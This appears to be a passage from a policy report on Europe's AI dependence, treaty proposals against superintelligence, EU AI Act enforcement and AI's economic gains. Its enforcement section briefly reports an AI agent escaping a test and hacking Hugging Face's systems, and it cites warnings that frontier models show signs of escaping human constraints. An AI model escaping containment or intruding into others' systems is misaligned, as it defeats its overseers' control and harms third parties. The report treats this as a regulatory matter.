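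3. **Switch to another supplier.** The ministry should already have contracts with at least two, preferably from different producer countries. In practice that would mean one American and one Chinese supplier, and few European ministries would send tax records to a service run from China. A second American supplier would help only if the order named a single company.
4. **Start the local model.** The ministry needs its own copy of an open-weight model and enough chips to run it, since a foreign government could also close a hosted service. If capacity is short, security alerts and urgent software repairs come first, and general questions from staff can wait.
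5. **Check the replacement's answers.** Another model will respond differently to the same instructions. A ministry that has rehearsed the switch will know where people need to check the results.
6. **Ask for access back.** Lawyers look for rights to notice or a transition period, and diplomats seek an exemption. They should not count on one, because the exemption of 26 June covered only American organisations.
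7. **Test before returning.** Fable 5 came back with an extra filter that blocked more harmless requests, so a task that worked before the interruption might fail afterwards.

Most of this works only if the ministry prepares beforehand. It has to pay for spare chips and a second contract in years when nothing goes wrong, which makes both easy to cut from the budget.

### American chips and Chinese models

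A domestic fallback usually contains a lot of foreign technology. CNAS's Sovereign AI Index tracks 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries. Woodward and Rogoyski cite its April edition, in which about 70 per cent had a foreign partner. In the August update, the figure was 63 per cent of national infrastructure and model projects. Four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner have an American one, or about half of the total. The true share may be higher, because the index includes only disclosed partners. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

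CNAS concludes that building national data centres to escape American clouds only moves the dependence to another layer of American technology. That is correct, but a cut-off would hurt sooner at some layers than at others. The US government stopped a model within hours. If it banned chip exports instead, chips already installed in Europe would normally keep running, and the harm would grow as they aged and demand rose. A government with its own computers would therefore gain time to negotiate or find other suppliers.

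The models are foreign too. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in projects in six countries, all outside the EU. Chinese models still matter to Europe because they now include several of the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.

A European government can download a Chinese model as a hedge against dependence on the United States. The government still has to test its copy for hidden weaknesses, and anyone can remove such a model's safeguards. China could also stop its companies from publishing later models, and Negele told Jahangir in July that China had begun to restrict access to some.

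The US government could also interfere with this hedge. In July 2026, reports emerged that it was considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked officials to distinguish services operated by Chinese companies from published models that people run on their own computers. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were arguing the opposite in Washington.

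American limits could stop American websites from distributing new versions of a model and American clouds from running them, but they would not erase copies already stored in European data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to download models while it is legal and store them alongside the computers needed to run them. This protects a country well against a cut-off of a few weeks, but less well against one lasting years, because the stored models would fall further behind.

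### Helberg's "sovereignty trap"

Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs and architect of Pax Silica, thinks governments are making a mistake by seeking digital sovereignty. *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (Helberg, 2026) addresses this argument to the United Nations and to governments in general. Helberg predicts "synchronized mediocrity" if forty countries each build a national cloud and a national model. They will produce near-identical products for markets too small to support them, he writes, and competition will wipe out their profits while American companies move on to something new.

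Helberg recommends "innovation sovereignty", the ability to invent what others have not. His example is 5G mobile networks. The United States had no large maker of the core equipment, so its companies bought it from trusted allies and concentrated on the software and services that run over the networks. He wants the members of Pax Silica to combine their strengths in the same way.

European advocates of sovereignty mostly reply that they do not want to copy everything. At a European conference on internet policy held before Helberg's essay appeared, Fabrizia Benini said the core aim was "choice" for citizens and businesses, together with partnerships with trusted countries, according to Digital Watch's *European Approaches to Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* (2025) likewise rejects the goal of a domestic alternative for every technology and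 defines sovereignty as leverage and choice. It still recommends that Europe hold at least 10 per cent of the world's compute, against about 6 per cent for the EU and Britain today.

Helberg's argument is strongest against national champions that have to earn a profit by selling what American companies already sell. It is much weaker against a fallback, which a government buys for the same reason it stores gas or vaccines. The argument also assumes that the trusted supplier will keep supplying. Helberg published the essay on 23 June, while the US government was barring every foreigner from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CNAS (2026) had observed in February that many countries were developing AI because they feared Washington would change the rules or restrict access. In August its researchers advised the US government to make access more predictable, since not even close allies would accept complete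 dependence.

The 5G example supports the European side as much as Helberg's. The United States felt safe buying from Nordic companies because their governments could hardly coerce it, and it kept the Chinese supplier Huawei out of its networks. It is just as cautious about AI. On 5 June, eighteen days before the essay, a presidential memorandum directed American national-security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that they recommend the same approach to everyone else.

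## The case for limiting the race through rules and treaties

Access contracts, European models and spare computers would help Europe keep using good AI. They would help much less if another country built superintelligence and no longer needed to honour its agreements, or built a system nobody could control. Some researchers therefore want European governments to use their influence to slow or limit the race.

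*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual alternative the "Vassal's Wager". A country allies with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will still respect its sovereignty after winning the race. The country must also hope that the superpower keeps the winning system under control, and it has little influence over whether that happens. If the two outcomes were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance, the chance of both would be only 64 per cent.

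The same group explains in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* why it expects allies to lose their value. It assumes that once AI does most AI research, the best system will also produce the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow. Much of the argument depends on this assumption. If chips limited progress more than ideas did, or if rivals could copy the leader's methods quickly, the lead might stop growing and the leader would still need its allies. Forethought also fears a runaway American lead, but concludes that allies should bargain while Washington still needs them.

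### A treaty that middle powers could start

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, drafted a treaty that it expects the United States and China to lead. Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would bar members from building superintelligence and require them to forbid work that brings it materially closer, because nobody knows how much further progress would produce it. Only members could own chips or chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. MIRI's summary adds sanctions against states that go ahead anyway and, if all else fails, "narrow, targeted" cyber or military operations against their facilities.

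Amadori and colleagues ask what other countries could do if neither superpower wanted such a treaty. Their coalition would adopt inspection rules like MIRI's and press outsiders to accept them. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. If an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. They would publish the red lines in advance and respond together, so that the outsider could not retaliate against one country alone.

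In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Few governments would accept that reading of international law today, and by the proposal's own account, its measures depart from established custom.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of the world's population. The EU has about 17 per cent of the GDP but only about 5.5 per cent of the population. Adding Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily meet the GDP condition, but would raise the population share to only about 9 per cent. Unless China joined at the start, European governments and their usual partners would need India or several other very populous countries to launch the agreement.

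Amadori and colleagues expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, because outsiders would lose more trade. Eventually each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last one outside would be isolated. But the early members would suffer heavily before then. If the import restrictions covered general-purpose models, European members would cut themselves off from American AI, a loss many of them feared after the June order.

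According to the proposal, even full isolation might not stop a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach. Economic pressure is therefore most likely to work before the great powers take superintelligence seriously, but that is also when European voters would see the least reason to bear the cost.

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 proposal for a European-led coalition with open membership, by contrast favours "ambiguous but justifiable" red lines over exact ones. Ambiguity discourages a developer from going right up to a red line, but it also makes an opponent more likely to cross one by mistake, and coalition members more likely to disagree about whether anyone has.

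### Whether rivals could trust each other

A treaty can last only if the great powers prefer shared restraint to winning. Suppose each of two rivals assigns a value of 4 to shared restraint, 3 to racing alone, 1 to a race between both, and 0 to holding back while the other races. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from restraint and 1 + 2*p* from racing. Restraint is better when *p* is above one half, and inspections help by raising *p*.

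If the government valued racing alone at 5, it could expect 1 + 4*p* from racing, which is always more than 4*p*, so it would race however good the inspections were. Governments that fear losing control of their own AI should value racing alone less, which is why advocates of a treaty put so much effort into persuading officials of that danger.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies verifying compliance and getting states to accept the necessary monitoring as key problems for any ban. It suggests that steering AI development may be more feasible than restricting what AI can do. Others have proposed an international agency, or a single international project modelled on the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union would not accept that plan, and the paper predicts similar obstacles for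 AI. It suggests a much smaller first step, which is to include Chinese experts in the existing international forums on AI safety.

### Europe as a go-between

A European government that hosts such a forum could send the invitations itself. Mediation requires far less of Europe than a sanctions coalition, because a mediator does not have to force anyone to agree. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends that Europe invest in safety science, promote the EU's code of practice as a global baseline, and work with "bridge powers" such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. Europe could then supply the technology that rivals use to check each other's compliance.

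Sweden did something similar in nuclear arms control. From 1976 it helped lead an international group of scientists who worked out how to detect underground tests, and the 1996 test-ban treaty drew on their work. The group's work did not make governments willing to agree to a treaty, but it meant that a detection method was available once they were.

BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports similar hopes from a meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa, where some participants wanted Canada to lead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* also describes bridge powers as trusted brokers, but focuses more on jointly developing and spreading AI than on reconciling the United States and China.

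Relations between the two great powers may leave little room for a mediator. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that if the great powers treat AI as a commodity, other countries can deal with both, but if they treat it as a weapon, other countries must choose a patron to get access. Mediation would then be hardest during a dangerous race, when it is most needed. The EU has also joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance, which weakens any claim to neutrality. Neutrality would matter less for technical work, since both sides could test a European inspection method themselves.

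### How the AI Act reaches foreign developers

The EU can regulate the models that foreign companies sell there without a treaty. As Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the EU's AI Act covers companies outside the EU if they supply the European market or if organisations in the EU use their systems' output. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

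The Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest this. Developers of such models must address dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

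These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the office's new powers.

| Article of the AI Act | What the AI Office can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check whether a developer is meeting its duties |
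| 92 | Test a model, with access to its source code if necessary | When the documents are not enough, or independent experts warn of a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |

The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. A developer can avoid a formal finding by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

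The EU has weakened other parts of the Act through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The rules for developers of general-purpose models, which are the most relevant to the race, are in force, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the delay does not affect their enforcement.

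### The first months of enforcement

The new powers arrived just after the kind of incident they were meant for. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking by their models, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

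On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models that carry systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the requests mark the end of a very cooperative period. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the EU could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

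By October the EU was investigating both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. If they do not also cover internal models, a developer could build superintelligence in California for its own use without any obligations to the EU.

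The AI Office is also small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Commission official said 38 people worked on the AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

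American pressure could deter the Commission from using its powers. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A recall would also hurt European users, as the US government's order to take Fable 5 offline did. The threat of a recall is therefore credible mainly against a model that Europeans would be afraid to keep using. Requesting information does Europe much less harm and gives its governments knowledge they now lack.

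The Act could influence models worldwide if developers found it easier to make one safe version for every market than a separate version for Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the disagreement about this. On one view, companies can sell the same model everywhere and add paperwork for Europe. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so signatories will find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. The second view is more plausible for training and safeguards than for reporting, which a company can easily limit to Europe. Meta has not signed the code, and X signed only its safety and security chapter.

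### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues looked for comparable rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Five are European (the EU, France, Germany, Britain and Switzerland), and the others include Brazil, Kenya and Japan. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a provision as absent only if they had completed a search and found none. An AI model proposed many of the classifications, which the researchers checked against the original texts.

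Of the 382 provisions in the study, only 85 (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of those and Brazil 18. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. France and Germany are among the ten because the study counts EU law separately, so people there have more protection than the figure suggests. Britain has twelve binding provisions, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Switzerland appears to rely on the reach of the EU's AI Act.

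Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires a developer to evaluate its model. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Prohibitions target uses of AI nearly four times as often as capabilities. A treaty against superintelligence would have to forbid a capability before anyone used it, so it would have little national law to build on. Only two jurisdictions use a computing threshold, and South Korea's, at 10^26 operations, is ten times the EU's.

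Counting provisions gives a long, demanding duty the same weight as a minor one. The study also leaves out military and national-security rules, and a rule's legal form can be a poor guide to its effect. Japan, for example, has no binding provisions, but companies there generally treat a ministry's guidance as an order. The main finding should hold despite these limits, because the gap between the EU and the rest is so large. Schwab and colleagues suggest that governments give their evaluators power to act on test results. Any country can do this without an international agreement.

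### Leicht's objections

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that efforts to govern American AI from abroad will fail. He says foreign rules work best when few politicians are paying attention, because officials can then agree on technical requirements and companies can get used to them before opposition forms. AI is now too prominent for that. A developer that finds an EU rule burdensome can ask the White House for help, and Leicht sees no way any American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy.

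Leicht calls the coalition plan of Amadori and colleagues, which he attributes to the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, "admirably honest" about what stopping the race would take. But he argues that it gives countries no way out once they have committed, and that it rewards any member that defects. He adds that such proposals do harm by letting American opponents portray safety rules as a foreign imposition. He would rather European safety advocates worked on defences against misuse and on their own countries' economic prospects. Schwab and colleagues found that most of the laws they studied already concern how people use AI, which is where Leicht thinks middle powers can achieve something.

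The European market may also become less valuable to AI developers if chips are scarce. A developer that earns 20 per cent of its revenue in Europe and has chips to spare would lose that 20 per cent by leaving, far more than the maximum fine of 3 per cent. If chips are scarce and customers elsewhere would pay only a tenth less for the same capacity, leaving would cost it just 2 per cent of revenue, and it might prefer to leave rather than change its model. However, forecasts of supply and demand do not clearly point to a shortage that severe.

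Just Security takes a position between Leicht and the treaty's advocates. It argues that managing the risks of AGI will eventually require a comprehensive treaty, but calls reaching one highly challenging and accepts that middle powers have little control over those risks.

### The 2026 calls to pace AI

Since Leicht made his case, some of the people building frontier AI have asked for limits. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

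Amodei detailed his plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The US government would be able to block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, who advises President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

China's official statements on AI also changed. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards.

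These statements weaken the claim that restraint has no support in the United States or China. An American government could now limit AI at the request of American companies, without appearing to give in to Brussels. If Chinese leaders share the fears in *Qiushi*, each side has more reason to think the other would prefer restraint to a race. But an essay does not bind the Chinese government, and the executives have kept competing while asking for common rules. Neither country has agreed to let the other inspect its data centres.

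The calls also leave Leicht's point about outsiders unanswered. The employees and Amodei addressed Washington, and Amodei's plan would give the US government more power over which models exist. A wait of 60 to 90 days would not let Mistral close a gap of six to twelve months. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could greatly reduce the danger of uncontrolled superintelligence but still leave Europe dependent on whichever models the two governments allowed.

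## Whether countries without a frontier developer fall behind economically

Depending on foreign models would matter less if Europeans could still keep most of the wealth that AI creates. Much of the dispute over *Europe 2031* is about whether they could.

If AI becomes a cheap input that competing companies sell to everyone, most of the gains will go to its users. Forethought gives reasons to hope for this. Companies that sell general-purpose technologies have often kept only a small fraction of the value those technologies create, and developers with similar products should undercut each other. AI also has to be combined with factories, physical labour, experts' know-how and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States.

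If AI stays scarce, its owners could keep most of the gains. A developer without enough chips to serve everyone can charge whatever the highest bidders will pay, or choose whom to serve. Once AI does most AI research, the leading developer's AI may improve too fast for rivals to compete on price. AI that could do expert work and run factories would also make European expertise and labour less valuable.

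### What a European manufacturer would keep

A simple formula shows how much is at stake for one country:

national gain = value created × adoption × (1 − supplier's share) × home-owned share

Value created is what AI would add if it were used for every suitable task, and adoption is the fraction of those tasks for which firms use it. The supplier's share goes to the foreign developer and its cloud company. The home-owned share is the part of the complementary assets, such as machines, know-how and brands, that people in the country own.

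Suppose AI could add €100 million a year at a European machine maker, and Europeans own three-quarters of the complementary assets.

| Supplier's share | Adoption | Calculation | Gain that stays in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 | €30 million |
| 80 per cent | 50 per cent | 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.75 | €7.5 million |
| 80 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.75 | €15 million |
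| 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 100 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.75 | €15 million |

If the supplier takes 80 per cent of the gain from AI instead of 20, Europe loses three-quarters of what it would have kept, and even full adoption makes up only part of the loss. But a firm that gives up a small share and hardly uses AI does no better than one that uses it widely and gives up four times the share. High prices also discourage adoption, and a firm that adopts AI widely without a second supplier gives the first one a chance to raise its share.

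The formula leaves out losses to workers and the government. If the €50 million a year that AI creates in the first case all came from cutting the payroll, workers would lose €50 million a year until they found other jobs, while Europeans would gain only €30 million as owners. With taxes at 40 per cent of payroll costs and 25 per cent of profits, the government would lose €20 million in payroll taxes and gain €10 million in profit taxes, or €2.5 million if the supplier took 80 per cent of the €50 million.

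It also leaves out competitors. If they use the same AI as a European exporter, much of the gain will reach customers as lower prices, and many of those customers live abroad. If competitors have better AI, the exporter may lose orders and end up worse off than before.

### How widely European firms use AI

Official figures for business adoption of AI are similar in the EU and the United States, but they cover different sets of firms. In the EU, the share of firms using AI rose from 7.7 per cent in 2021 to 20 per cent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open-data portal. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the American share at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026. The American figure includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which the EU figure leaves out, and small firms use AI less.

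The Federal Reserve (2026) compared surveys and found that estimates of AI adoption in the United States alone range from 18 to 78 per cent. The higher figure gives large employers more weight. According to TechInformed, this helps explain the gap, since firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of American firms but only 27 per cent of employment. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census survey by employment and gets only 32 per cent, so most of the gap must come from differences in the surveys' respondents and questions.

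For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) put the same question to about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries in January and February 2026. In the United States, 43 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32 per cent in the six European countries, where the share ranged from 26 per cent in Italy to 36 per cent in Britain. In official surveys, 7 per cent of American firms and 4 per cent of EU firms said they used AI to produce goods or services in 2025.

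Differences in workers' ages, education and occupations, and in the industries and sizes of their firms, accounted for 55 per cent of the gap in AI use between European and American workers. When Bick and colleagues also included whether employers encouraged staff to use AI, they accounted for nearly all of it. This does not prove that encouragement would close the gap, because some employers may encourage AI use because their staff already use it. But Europeans could buy the same commercial models as Americans at the time, so the lack of a European developer is unlikely to have caused the gap.

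The share of firms using AI varies more within the EU than between the EU and the United States. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 42 per cent of Danish firms use AI, compared with 8.4 per cent of Polish firms and 5.2 per cent of Romanian ones. None of these surveys covers China.

Bick and colleagues calculate that output per hour grew by 85 per cent in the United States between 1995 and 2025, and by 29 per cent in the euro area. Earlier research linked the divergence to America's greater production and use of computers, software and communications equipment. European firms could buy the same technology, so cheap AI would not by itself stop Europe falling behind again.

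### What AI has done for productivity so far

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that adopting AI raised EU firms' output per worker by 4 per cent, with no loss of jobs. The gains went mainly to medium and large firms. The study used data on more than 12,000 firms between 2019 and 2024. Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and more innovative to begin with, so comparing them with other firms would exaggerate AI's effect. To avoid this, the researchers matched EU firms with American firms of the same sector and size and with similar management and investment, and used the American firms' adoption rate in place of the European firms' own.

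The method works only if the American rate affects European productivity through AI alone, which is hard to prove. Aldasoro and colleagues also count big-data analytics as AI, and their data end before AI agents could do long tasks. Their result is therefore better evidence about ordinary business software than about frontier models.

Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, also finds a positive correlation between AI use and productivity in European data, strongest for image recognition and process automation. This doesn't establish causation, but it suggests that some gains do not depend on access to frontier models. For example, a camera system that spots faulty parts seldom needs the newest language model.

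Bick and colleagues asked users of generative AI how much time it had saved them in the past week. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 2.3 per cent in the United States and between 1.0 and 1.8 per cent in the European countries. That would give the United States a productivity advantage of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, if workers judged their savings correctly and used the time to produce more.

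Bick and colleagues also compared American industries and found that each additional 10 percentage points of worker adoption was associated with 3.7 points of extra productivity growth between 2019 and 2025. If the same relationship held across countries, the gap in adoption between American and European workers would give the United States about four points more productivity growth. But industries that adopted AI early may have differed in other ways, and the researchers do not claim that AI caused the growth, so the smaller estimate is safer.

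These effects are still hard to find in national statistics. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI has had only a small effect on American productivity. They think most of the recent improvement has causes that predate generative AI. Ma (2026) reports a more optimistic view in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. In this view, firms first spend time and money learning to use a new technology, which holds measured productivity down, and the United States is now starting to see the return.

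The economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, takes a view between these two. He told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, in July 2026 that AI had perhaps added a total of half a percentage point to American productivity since 2019. He thinks about a tenth of firms have learned to use it well, and expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent. After ten years, a country that missed all of that acceleration would be about 9 per cent poorer than if it had kept up. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told the same outlet that he saw no "AI miracle" in the American figures.

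### What the data-centre boom has added to American GDP

So far the United States has gained little from building AI infrastructure. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3 per cent of GDP for American production.

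Furman estimates that the boom raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of higher share prices on spending. These figures leave out any productivity gains from AI, and he calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". He also warns in *What If* that the Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because its builders estimated it using data from calmer times.

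The estimate covers the benefit of building AI infrastructure, while most of the fear in Europe is about missing the later benefits of using or owning it. Europe has probably missed little growth so far by hosting few data centres, and a building boom would add little to its GDP, because most of the money would go to imported chips. The case for building more data centres therefore has to rest on secure access or future profits.

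### Cheaper models and dearer chips

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was dropping about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs €1 million in AI fees today would cost about €77,000 in a year and €6,000 in two.

This is the best evidence that users will keep most of the gains, but it applies only to firms for which older AI capabilities are good enough. Leicht objects that the best models do not get cheaper, which matters wherever a firm can lose customers to a competitor with a better model. It matters less to a hospital that uses AI to write up consultations than to a drug company racing for a patent.

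Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that demand from AI has raised the prices of hardware inputs such as memory chips, and that the increases are reaching consumer electronics. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI-related price rises have been large enough to raise overall American inflation.

These price rises show that chips are scarce, but not that AI developers can keep the gains. Memory makers are the first to profit from a memory shortage. High prices also attract investment. A paper discussed in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. If demand grows more slowly than the capacity this spending adds, the shortage will end.

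Open-weight models also limit what developers can charge. Few Americans use them yet. Carollo and colleagues cite spending data in which fewer than 6 per cent of businesses pay for the platforms associated with such models. But the models have recently become much more popular on services that let heavy users pick the cheapest model for each job. Even a substitute that few customers use can hold prices down if it is good enough that the others could switch.

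### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that better models will quickly turn into economic power, as they do in the scarce-AI outcome. They expect AI to keep improving fast, but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may find promising drugs much faster, for example, but patients benefit only after clinical trials, which take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that adoption lags behind invention, and by decades in uses where mistakes are dangerous.

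If Kapoor and colleagues are right, getting a model a year late would do Europe little harm, because hospitals and ministries everywhere need longer than that to reorganise around it. The largest gains would go to countries that reformed their institutions first, whether or not they had a frontier developer. Kapoor and colleagues think slow institutions can change, and they ask, for instance, whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing of new drugs. Their argument is consistent with the finding that employers' attitudes explain much of the transatlantic gap in AI use.

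AI developers can adapt faster than the rest of the economy because they can change how they work within weeks and don't need a regulator to approve their experiments. Carollo and colleagues note that AI coding tools already speed up AI research, so the leading developers could pull away while other industries adapt slowly.

Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI has progressed fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the gap between these and open-ended tasks is growing. When they had frontier agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly, and newer models could soon change the result. Slow institutions also give less protection in industries where new companies can start without relying on them. For example, a software firm built around AI agents does not have to wait for older competitors to reorganise.

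### Industrial AI and Chinese competition

Many Europeans hope that the continent's factories will make up for its lack of frontier models. Brookings sees an opening for Europe in industrial AI because American companies dominate it less than general-purpose AI. But Europe would also have to compete with China, which installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. China had about two million in operation, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, and its current five-year plan puts AI-powered robotics at the centre of industrial policy.

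Cheap AI would not protect European manufacturers from this competition. Chinese factories could run the same models, and the company that built good machines at the lowest cost would win most orders. Most complementary assets are outside the United States, as Forethought says, but many are in China. European consumers would benefit from cheaper goods even as European factories lost business.

Brookings therefore advises Europe, Japan and South Korea to concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence maintenance rather than compete on price or scale. Buyers in these sectors care who controls a machine and which country's law applies to its maker. A regulator might reject a Chinese power-grid controller, however cheap it is. Competing manufacturers could also improve a shared model through federated training, in which each factory keeps its raw data on site, trains a copy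 of the model on them and shares only the changes to the model.

This strategy is sensible, but its market is much smaller than the term "industrial AI" suggests. Most buyers of cars and machine tools care a good deal about price. Other governments could also use the same security argument to favour their own suppliers, which would limit European exports. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

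European firms also have no obvious lead yet in using AI, despite Europe's real advantages in data and engineering skill. In a Eurobarometer survey published in October 2026, 42 per cent of small and medium-sized firms used AI or software that helps to manage staff, but most called their use limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). For the United States, Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs* quotes a New York Fed survey in which about half of the region's manufacturers used AI in 2026, up from 26 per cent a year earlier.

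### What would show who keeps the gains

| What to watch | Sign that users keep the gains | Sign that AI's owners keep them |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | The best models get cheaper along with older ones | Only older models get cheaper |
| Access | Europeans can buy as much capacity as Americans, on the same terms | Developers serve American customers first or set national quotas |
| Competition | Open-weight and rival models stay close to the leaders | The leaders pull further ahead each year |
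| Profits | Profits rise mainly at firms that use AI | Developers and cloud companies keep high margins after the chip shortage ends |
| Growth | Countries that use AI equally grow at similar rates | The United States outgrows countries that use AI just as much |

Growth is the most direct test. Denmark and Sweden have no frontier developer but use AI far more than most of Europe. If their productivity kept pace with that of the United States, other European countries could hope to do the same by using AI better. If they fell behind despite using AI as much, adoption alone would not be enough. But a difference in growth would take several years to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, and by then Europe would have less bargaining power. Changes in prices and access would show up much sooner.

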